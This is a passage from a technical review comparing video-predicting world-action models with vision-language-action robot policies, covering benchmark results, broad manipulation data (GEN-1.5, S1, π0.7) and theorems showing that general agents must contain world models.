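The average weights the five groups equally, counting standard and randomised scenes as one group. VPP2 has a large lead over the VLAs, but not all of it comes from predicting the future. For this benchmark, its designers gave it the first image of each attempt and eight images from the previous eight seconds, which helps with memory tasks. The VLA DM0.5 also did well on those tasks. VPP2's scores on precision and long tasks are better evidence that video-based training helps with difficult movements the robot has practised.

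The Open tasks are the most relevant to generalisation, and no WAM or VLA in the table reached 5% on them. VPP2 was only half a percentage point ahead of Xiaomi-Robotics-1. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, succeeded in 31% of attempts despite doing very badly at precise movements. When the scenes were randomised, VPP2's success rate fell by almost three quarters, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only a small fraction.

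Robot policies may fail at new kinds of task because they can't work out which movements a goal requires, even when they can perform many of them. An experiment by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained VPP2 on instructions for individual steps in five groups of RoboDojo tasks and let a vision-language model choose the next step. Average success rose from 27.6% to 57.6%, and success at tic-tac-toe rose from zero to 38%. A language-based planner and a video-based policy may therefore complement each other.

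At least one system has scored higher than VPP2 on RoboDojo. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, a September 2026 paper, introduces RoboDawn, which uses a vision-language model to control the robot by issuing a series of commands. The paper reports an average success rate of 35.7% without demonstrations and 47.2% with one. RoboDawn can retry after a mistake, and its success rate without demonstrations rose from 23.7% to 35.7% when the researchers raised the limit from 60 commands to 240. Le Fil Robotique reports that another company, Simate, claimed first place for its system a month before Robotera did.

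Scores for such agents aren't directly comparable with those for trained policies. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) examines how several agents prepared for RoboDojo, and distinguishes general tools from task-specific code and notes saved from earlier attempts. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which follows the same input rules as the GPT-6 Astra entry, describes written notes for four of the tasks. Such help can make a task less new even if the agent has never trained on it. However, Chen and colleagues also test official entries on hidden layouts to discourage tuning to the public ones.

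### Behaviour and internal features

Success rates don't show whether a WAM acts differently from a VLA. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) examined the movements and internal activity of four WAMs and three VLAs. On LIBERO, six of the seven succeeded in more than 95% of attempts, but the VLAs moved objects that weren't part of the task about 20 times as far as Cosmos-Policy, a WAM, did. WAMs also tended to move more smoothly, though VLA-JEPA, which Mai et al. count as a WAM, was barely smoother than the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ by one measure.

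Mai and colleagues think these results show the value of predicting the future while acting. Fast-WAM, which doesn't predict the future while acting, disturbed other objects as much as the VLAs did. But VLA-JEPA doesn't either, and it disturbed other objects far less than LingBot-VA, which does. LingBot-VA attempted only the longest LIBERO tasks, so its comparison with VLA-JEPA isn't quite fair. The differences could come from the models' training data or other parts of their design.

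To study internal activity, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a combination of a few features, chosen from a large set. The researchers sorted features into three types: memorised ones tied to particular episodes, reactive ones that describe the present, and predictive ones that carry information about what comes next. One of the seven measures they used for this was

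$$\text{score}(j) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T_j}\Big[\max_{1 \le k \le H} \cos(d_j, y_{t+k})\Big],$$

where $T_j$ is the set of moments when feature $j$ is active, $d_j$ is the pattern of activity that the feature stands for, $y_{t+k}$ is the network's state $k$ steps later in the same episode, and $H$ is how many steps ahead the researchers looked. The score is high if the feature resembles the network's later states.

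A feature for something that never changes, such as the colour of the table, could also get a high score, so the measure is more useful alongside the others, one of which tests how well a feature predicts the robot's next actions. LingBot-VA, which generates video before acting, had the clearest predictive features. Models that predict only during training had fewer distinct ones, and Cosmos-Policy mixed information about the future with other information.

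This result is partly due to how the models work, because a network that generates a video of the future must represent that future somewhere, and the researchers included that part of the network in their analysis. The result doesn't show that the robot uses the information to choose its actions. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is associative rather than causal. A causal test would change a predictive feature and check whether the robot acts differently, much as Tang and colleagues did when they swapped the order of predicted steps.

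### What the comparisons test

The table groups the tests by what was new compared with the policy's training.

| Tests | What is new |
|---|---|
| LIBERO, RoboTwin with mixed training scenes, the Franka trials, RoboDojo on real robots, and RoboDojo's precision, memory and long tasks | Little except the arrangement of objects |
| LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, RoboTwin with only tidy training scenes, and RoboDojo's randomised scenes | Mostly appearance and surroundings, and sometimes the wording or objects |
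| The robot-hand trials | The robot body, compared with pretraining, and then objects or surroundings |
| VLABench | Objects, textures and instructions |
| LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-OOD | Positions, goals and combinations of familiar objects |
| Unseen combinations in RoboCasa365 | The sequence of steps |
| RoboDojo's Open tasks | The goal, but not the skills it needs |
| VPP2's trials on ALOHA | The surroundings and perhaps some tasks |

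None of these tests clearly requires a new kind of task. RoboDojo's Open tasks exclude new kinds by design. VPP2's ALOHA trials may include some, but confirming that would require checking which motions were in the training data. The rankings therefore can't show whether WAMs are better than VLAs at new kinds of task. DreamZero's trials on handshakes, knots and unfamiliar verbs test this more directly, though their samples are small.

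*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) included new motions but tested a world model as an aid to a VLA instead of comparing the two. The VLA proposed eight actions, and the world model chose the one with the best predicted result. This raised the success rate from 65% to 77% on sixteen main tasks, and from 25% to 49% on variants with familiar families of objects. An untrained predictor made the choices worse, so the gain came from the learned dynamics. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model because the VLA rarely proposed a useful action.

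## GEN-1.5 and broad manipulation data as a rival explanation

A robot may be able to do a new task simply because its training data already contain most of the movements the task needs. On this view, a wide range of real manipulation data is enough to produce new behaviour, without training the robot to predict the future. The best-known example is GEN-1.5, a model the robotics company Generalist released in August 2026. It can attempt a task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, and it has used tools in ways its demonstrations didn't show.

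### What GEN-1.5 learns to predict

Generalist doesn't disclose GEN-1.5's full training objective, so we can't tell from the model whether imitation alone is enough. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that takes in 30 seconds of video, language and other sensor readings, and outputs 100 actions per second. The company measures the model's progress by how well it predicts the next action in held-out recordings. But engineers can score a model on actions and also train it to predict images, as they do with Fast-WAM. Generalist says it added no objective to encourage improvisation, which leaves open whether it added one for predicting future observations.

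GEN-1.5 may combine world models with other methods. In a post about the earlier GEN-1, Generalist (2026) says that the model isn't "just a world model" and that the company had spent over a year combining ideas from VLAs, world models and other approaches.

The source of GEN-1's abilities is clearer. Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch on its own recordings of physical work, whereas DreamZero started from a generator trained on web video. GEN-1 is therefore good evidence that a robot model doesn't need web video if it has enough other data, whatever its training objective.

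### Half a million hours of manipulation

GEN-0, the first model in the series, was trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data. GEN-1 was trained on more than 500,000 hours, about a thousand times the 500 hours DreamZero used for its AgiBot trials. Generalist says that people recorded the data with cheap wearable devices while they worked, and that neither model's pretraining included robot data.

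Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that larger models made better use of this data. On a long task withheld from training, a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued. The company also pretrained models on different amounts of data and then trained each one further on particular tasks. The error in predicting the next action followed a power law,

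$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each task. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, but halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. Lower error on recordings doesn't guarantee a better robot, as the experiments on causal confusion showed, but blind tests on real robots also found higher success rates after more pretraining.

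The gains are clearest in three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 without pretraining succeeded in 19% of attempts on average, pretrained GEN-0 in 64% and GEN-1 in 99%. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because both versions are GEN-0. The rise to 99% also reflects reinforcement learning and new methods for running the model. GEN-1 had about an hour of robot data for each task, so these results show that broad data help a robot learn a task quickly, but they don't show that it can do new kinds of task. Generalist says that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%, and the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* reasonably asks how many.

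Generalist concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the amount. Its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets gives this only mixed support. On tasks meant to test generalisation, the model pretrained on data collected for specific tasks had the lowest prediction error, and the eight models' errors differed by less than 4%. On a second measure, which penalises a model for proposing actions far from the recorded ones, the model pretrained on a mixture of broader data did best.

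### Copying a task after one demonstration

A person shows GEN-1.5 a new task by performing it once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. A program puts the recorded images and movements into the model's 30-second memory and fills the rest with live images from the robot. The model then produces actions for the robot without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models do something similar when a prompt includes a worked example.

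Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet. The model succeeded in 59% of attempts after one demonstration. When the researchers instead adjusted its weights in ten small steps, using five minutes of demonstrations per task (about 50 examples), it succeeded in 83%.

These averages don't show how much the model relies on the demonstration. A marker lying next to an empty cup suggests a task by itself, so a useful control would be to run the same scenes with no demonstration, or with one of a different task. One recording suggests that the demonstration does affect which task the robot does. The robot unzipped a pencil pouch after one demonstration and took money out of the pouch after another. When the operator loaded both demonstrations together, the robot did the two tasks in sequence and added the movements needed between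 them.

Generalist compares learning from a few seconds of demonstration to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, and doesn't claim that this can teach a robot to grasp or twist. It reports that the ten training steps change the weights by less than 0.15%. Both points fit the idea that broad data supply the skills and the demonstration determines which ones the model uses. They would also fit a model that had learned some general physics during pretraining.

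### The brush, the banana and the dustpan

GEN-1.5's most striking behaviour came after some extra training, not from a single demonstration. Researchers trained it on five minutes of recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes one version in which the robot first used its other hand to push the blocks onto the dustpan.

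The banana is a new object that needs a familiar motion. The dustpan task requires lifting and tipping, which need different contact from sweeping, so by that standard the robot did a new kind of task compared with its five minutes of extra training. It is much harder to tell whether the task was also new compared with pretraining. Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes for similar activities and found little resemblance in the closest ones, but it searched by written description, which could miss similar movements. Scooping flour into a bowl takes much the same movement, and a recording labelled "cleaning the kitchen" may include someone emptying a dustpan.

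Generalist also found that improvisation was stronger after fewer steps of extra training. This suggests that the behaviour comes from pretraining and that training on a narrow task gradually suppresses it. But the company describes the banana and dustpan examples without giving success rates, so we can't tell how often the robot improvises well.

### Skild's S1: the same data with different prompts

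In the same month, Skild AI released S1, which unlike GEN-1.5 was designed for in-context learning. *Introducing S1* explains that S1's pretraining specifies each task only through a demonstration, which may show a different scene or body, and that the model learns to predict the right actions for its own situation. Skild AI has left the training details for later posts, so S1's results can't isolate the effect of imitation either.

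The company did, however, compare a policy trained to follow video demonstrations with one trained to follow written instructions. Both used the same data and computing power, and their networks were otherwise the same. The table shows the average success rate for individual steps of a task.

| Task given as | Practised tasks, 1,000 hours of data | Unseen tasks, 100,000 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
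| Written instructions | 53% | 9% |
| One video | 43% | 66% |

If broad data alone were enough, the policy with written instructions should have done much better on unseen tasks. The two policies had the same coverage, so the difference must come from how each was given the task. Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that language leaves out much of what a robot needs to know, such as exactly how to move. But a video also gives away much of the solution, so S1's 66% measures something different from DreamZero's progress on new tasks, where the robot had only written instructions.

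S1's unseen tasks included motions that Skild AI says were new to the model, such as digging into soil to make room for a plant and flipping a pancake. These are better candidates for new task categories than most of the benchmark tasks. Some tasks last up to ten minutes and involve dozens of steps.

The 66% figure measures S1's success on individual steps, not whole tasks. After a failure, a person stepped in so that the robot could attempt the next step. If every step succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would finish a five-step task without help in about 13% of attempts, and a ten-step task in about 2%. These estimates are rough because real steps vary in difficulty and S1 often retries. Still, videos of complete ten-minute tasks probably show better than average attempts.

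Skild AI also measured how many demonstrations one video can replace. The policy with written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's success rate after one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86%.

### π0.7: an optional picture of the future

Physical Intelligence, the company behind $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, has published more about its methods. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), it offered other companies access to its latest models, but the newest model it has named is $\pi_{0.7}$, from April.

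*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with 5 billion parameters that learns to reproduce recorded actions, including those of earlier models. Besides an instruction, each training example can include labels for speed, quality and mistakes. These labels let the model learn from poor attempts without treating them as good ones. A quarter of the examples also include a picture of the scene a few seconds later. With that picture, choosing an action becomes much like inverse dynamics.

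When the robot is running, the $\pi_{0.7}$ policy can take such pictures from a separate world model as goals, or work without them. This makes it more informative than GEN-1.5 or S1. The policy did about equally well with and without the pictures on short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping headphones. So it can do some new tasks without generating pictures of the future.

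The pictures helped more when the situation was less familiar. In the training data, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way round, and $\pi_{0.7}$ needed the pictures to reverse the task. The pictures also helped a large industrial robot fold shirts, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding laundry. The robot succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who were also new to folding shirts with it. Similarly, in tests by Tang and colleagues, generated video helped only in unfamiliar conditions. But every version of $\pi_{0.7}$ in these comparisons had trained with pictures of the future, so the results don't show how well it would do if it were trained without them.

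Ai and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the coverage explanation. They trained one version without the 20% of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short unseen tasks. Both versions had the same amount of data, so variety must have made the difference. This test is better evidence about new tasks than DreamZero's comparison of varied and repetitive data, which used only easy, familiar jobs. However, the most varied data may also have contained the tasks most similar to the test tasks, in which case the policy may not have generalised very far.

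The robot still needed a lot of help with longer tasks. For example, a person had to coach it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. The researchers could then train a second model to give those instructions, without recording any new movements, so that the robot could do the task on its own.

$\pi_{0.7}$ often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and in 60% to 80% of attempts at unseen ones. Ai and colleagues say they can't be certain which tasks were unseen, because related skills may appear elsewhere in the data under another label. They argue that this matters little in practice if the robot can recombine what it has learned. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is a useful robot, but it doesn't show whether the robot could handle a motion that is absent from its data.

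The companies also chose their own tasks and scored their own robots. Models can do much worse on outside tests, as the older $\pi_{0.5}$ did on RoboDojo's Open tasks. For a stronger test of coverage, researchers could remove every recording of scooping and tipping before pretraining, then give the robot a dustpan. They would probably have to use a smaller model, because GEN-1.5's pretraining ran for more than eight months.

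### Video as a cheaper source of coverage

Supporters of world models can accept that coverage matters and argue that video is the easiest way to get it. Skild AI's comparison of data sources supports this argument, rating first-person video of people as varied and easy to collect but unlike the robot's own experience. Data from remotely controlled robots is closer to that experience but less varied and harder to collect. A WAM such as DreamZero can combine both kinds of data.

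A world model can also supply examples of new behaviours to a policy that learns by imitation. When asked to perform new verbs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 mostly repeated tasks from its training data. NVIDIA trained its successor, GR00T N1.5, on 50 examples of each new behaviour from DreamGen's generated videos. It learned eight new verbs with an average success rate of 47%, ranging from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button. The two models also differ in other ways, but GR00T N1.5's result shows that generated examples can teach a robot movements for which it has no recorded demonstrations.

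Generated examples are only useful if they get the movement right, and Zhao and colleagues found that small errors around the gripper can make a convincing video useless. Recordings of real work don't have this problem. Generalist argues that web video and vision-language training are crutches while robot data are scarce, and that companies with enough data can do without them.

Prediction may still do more than make up for missing data, since it helped Fast-WAM with the same robot recordings. But those tests used tasks the robots had trained on and a far smaller dataset than Generalist's, so the benefit might shrink as the data covers more kinds of manipulation. Researchers could check this by training models with and without video prediction on increasing amounts of the same data, then testing them on motions excluded from all of it.

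## A theorem on why agents that reach many goals must encode a predictive model

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals contains a world model. An outsider could work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone, so the agent must hold that information in some form. This would also apply to an imitation policy that learned from broad data to do new tasks, if the range of goals it could reach were wide enough.

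People often take a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby to make a similar claim, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows much less, since even a controller that does the same thing in every situation could count as a model.

### Goals, failures and the error bound

The new theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state the world is in, and each action has a fixed probability of leading from one state to another. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. A robot with a block fits this description if the block is either standing or lying down, a push topples it 70% of the time, and the robot can always stand it up again. A robot that can crush an egg doesn't fit, because it can't get back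 to the state where the egg was whole.

A goal is a sequence of steps, each a state or action that has to come immediately, next or eventually. For example, a cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen eventually and then start the dishwasher. A goal can also allow alternative sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen and then the living room, or the other way round. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

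The agent may make mistakes, but on every goal up to depth $n$ its success rate must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent reaches a goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

Let $p$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat p$ the estimate an outsider can get from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

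$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The guarantee improves as the agent handles longer goals and weakens as $\delta$ approaches 1. If the agent fails completely at even one of the goals, $\delta$ is 1 and there is no guarantee.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the robot has learned how often a push topples the block, and an engineer wants to find out. The engineer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

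- Touch the left side of the table, then push the standing block ten times and topple it at most $k$ times.
- Touch the right side, then push the standing block ten times and topple it more than $k$ times.

The robot's first movement commits it to one alternative. After that, each push has the same probability of toppling the block, whichever side the robot touched, so the robot can improve its chances only by choosing the likelier alternative at the start.

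| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ topples | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at $k = 7$, so the engineer divides 7 by 10 and gets 70%. This matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at the same place for any probability between about 65% and 74%. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 14 percentage points for ten pushes and 1.4 points for a thousand. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the first movement counts as one step and each push and its result count as two.

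The method also works with quite unreliable agents. If $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may pick the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely to come true as the better one. It could then choose either side at $k = 6$ or $k = 7$, but not at 5 or 8. The first switch to the left therefore comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the engineer's estimate is between 60% and 80%.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that simpler goals are enough. In these, the agent chooses between trying for a run of topples and trying for a run of failed pushes. A perfect agent would choose three topples in a row (a 34% chance) over one failed push (30%), and one failed push over four topples in a row (24%). Only topple probabilities between about 68% and 72% fit both choices, so in this example goals of at most four pushes narrow the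 range more than ten pushes did.

To recover the whole model, the engineer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 6.6 percentage points with goals of depth 10 to 3.1 points with depth 200. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error stayed above 15 points at every goal depth. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the method can work even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

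However, these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent built to have one. It didn't test whether agents trained in other ways, such as by imitation, also contain one.

### Why one-step goals are not enough

The result doesn't hold for agents that only have to reach goals one step ahead. To topple a block with a single action, a robot needs to know that pushing works better than tapping, but not whether pushing works 70% of the time or 30%. If it makes ten pushes and has to choose between the goals "at most six topples" and "more than six", the better choice depends on how often pushing works.

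Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider who sees only the choices of a one-step agent, even a perfect one, can't narrow down the probability that an action has any given effect. In their proof, all actions have the same effects, so every choice is perfect and the choices are consistent with any value of that probability.

"One step" here describes the goals, not how the agent makes decisions. The theorem still applies to a policy that picks each movement without planning ahead, if its movements reliably complete long tasks.

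### Containing a model and learning to predict

The theorem applies to any sufficiently capable agent, however it was trained. An imitation policy that met the conditions would contain a predictive model, just as a WAM would, even if nobody had trained it to predict anything. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether engineers should train robots to predict video.

Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. But one could also conclude that engineers needn't build them, because a model will emerge in any policy that becomes general enough. Experiments like Fast-WAM's, which compared training with and without prediction on the same data, can test which approach needs less data or works more reliably.

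"Contain" here also means only that the probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices. The agent may never use them to plan. It needn't have learned any general laws either, because a huge table of what each action does in each state would satisfy the theorem.

The more serious limit for robots is that the theorem only shows that an agent that already reaches many goals must contain a predictive model. It doesn't show that a robot with such a model will be able to do a new task, such as ironing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also emphasises that the model only has to cover what the goals test. A robot that only moves cups could reach all its goals without knowing anything about cloth.

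### Adapting to changes in the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem, in which the goal stays fixed and the environment changes. The theorem is that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model describes which things influence which, so the agent can use it to predict what happens when someone interferes with them.

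A change here means a "local intervention", which is altering one feature of the environment by a rule that doesn't depend on the other features. The rule might fix the feature at one value, shift it by a set amount or swap yes for no. Hiding one of the agent's inputs also counts, as do random mixtures of changes, but new goals and entirely new features don't. The agent knows which change has happened but gets no practice afterwards.

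Suppose a program uses patients' temperatures to judge whether they have an infection. Infections cause fevers, but the same medical records would fit a world in which fevers caused infections. The difference matters once every patient has taken a drug that removes fever. A program with the right causal model would then disregard normal temperatures, while one with the wrong model would classify the patients as healthy.

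Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision under every such change, an outsider can almost always reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. They again find where the agent's decision switches, this time by mixing changes in different proportions. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

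The proof assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant feature of the environment. Moving a camera is only one such change, so a policy that passes the swapped-camera tests may still lack a causal model of how objects behave. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a diagnosis but almost never of a robot's actions. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) say in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

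Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes more causal knowledge than reaching new goals. For example, a hob might have a warning lamp that comes on as the plate heats up. A robot that knows how likely each action is to leave the plate hot and the lamp lit can plan for any goal in that kitchen. It needs to know whether the heat turns on the lamp or the lamp heats the plate only if something changes, such as when someone removes the bulb.

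### Robots that see only part of the scene

The 2025 theorem assumes the agent sees the full state of the world, but a robot's cameras don't show how heavy a box is or what is inside a closed drawer. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents with incomplete observations, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below 0.5.

Two assumptions limit how useful this extension is for robots. It defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. The goals in the proof also have no deadline, so after its first movement the agent can succeed by moving at random for long enough. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. The result can also fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities.

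Nayebi instead asks what an outsider can learn about the agent's predictions of its own observations. Suppose the robot can either bet that a push will topple the block or take a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 65% ticket but prefers a 75% ticket to the bet, it must put the chance of a topple at around 70%. With ten tickets, from 5% to 95%, an outsider can recover a perfect agent's prediction to within 5 percentage points. Only asking the robot to bet for or against a topple wouldn't give this precision, because it would bet on a topple whether it put the chance at 60% or 90%.

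Nayebi also proved a version of the original theorem that requires good performance only on average. This suits robots better, since they fail completely at some tasks, but the guarantee is weaker. If the agent falls 10% short of the best possible success rate on average, the bound on the average error stays above 10 percentage points however long the goals are.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, repeatedly return an agent to the same situation and test it to recover a model of what it will observe. The resets don't have to be exact, which helps because nobody can put a crumpled shirt back in precisely the same position.

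An agent that can't see everything also needs memory. Yamin and colleagues consider agents that must work out which environment they are in. If two boxes look identical but differ in weight, a robot that handles both well must remember something that tells them apart, such as how far each moved in a test push. A policy that acts only on the current image can't store this information.

An agent can remember which box is which without having a model of how boxes move. Yamin and colleagues prove that an outsider can recover an approximate model from the agent's memory if the memory also contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of related goals.
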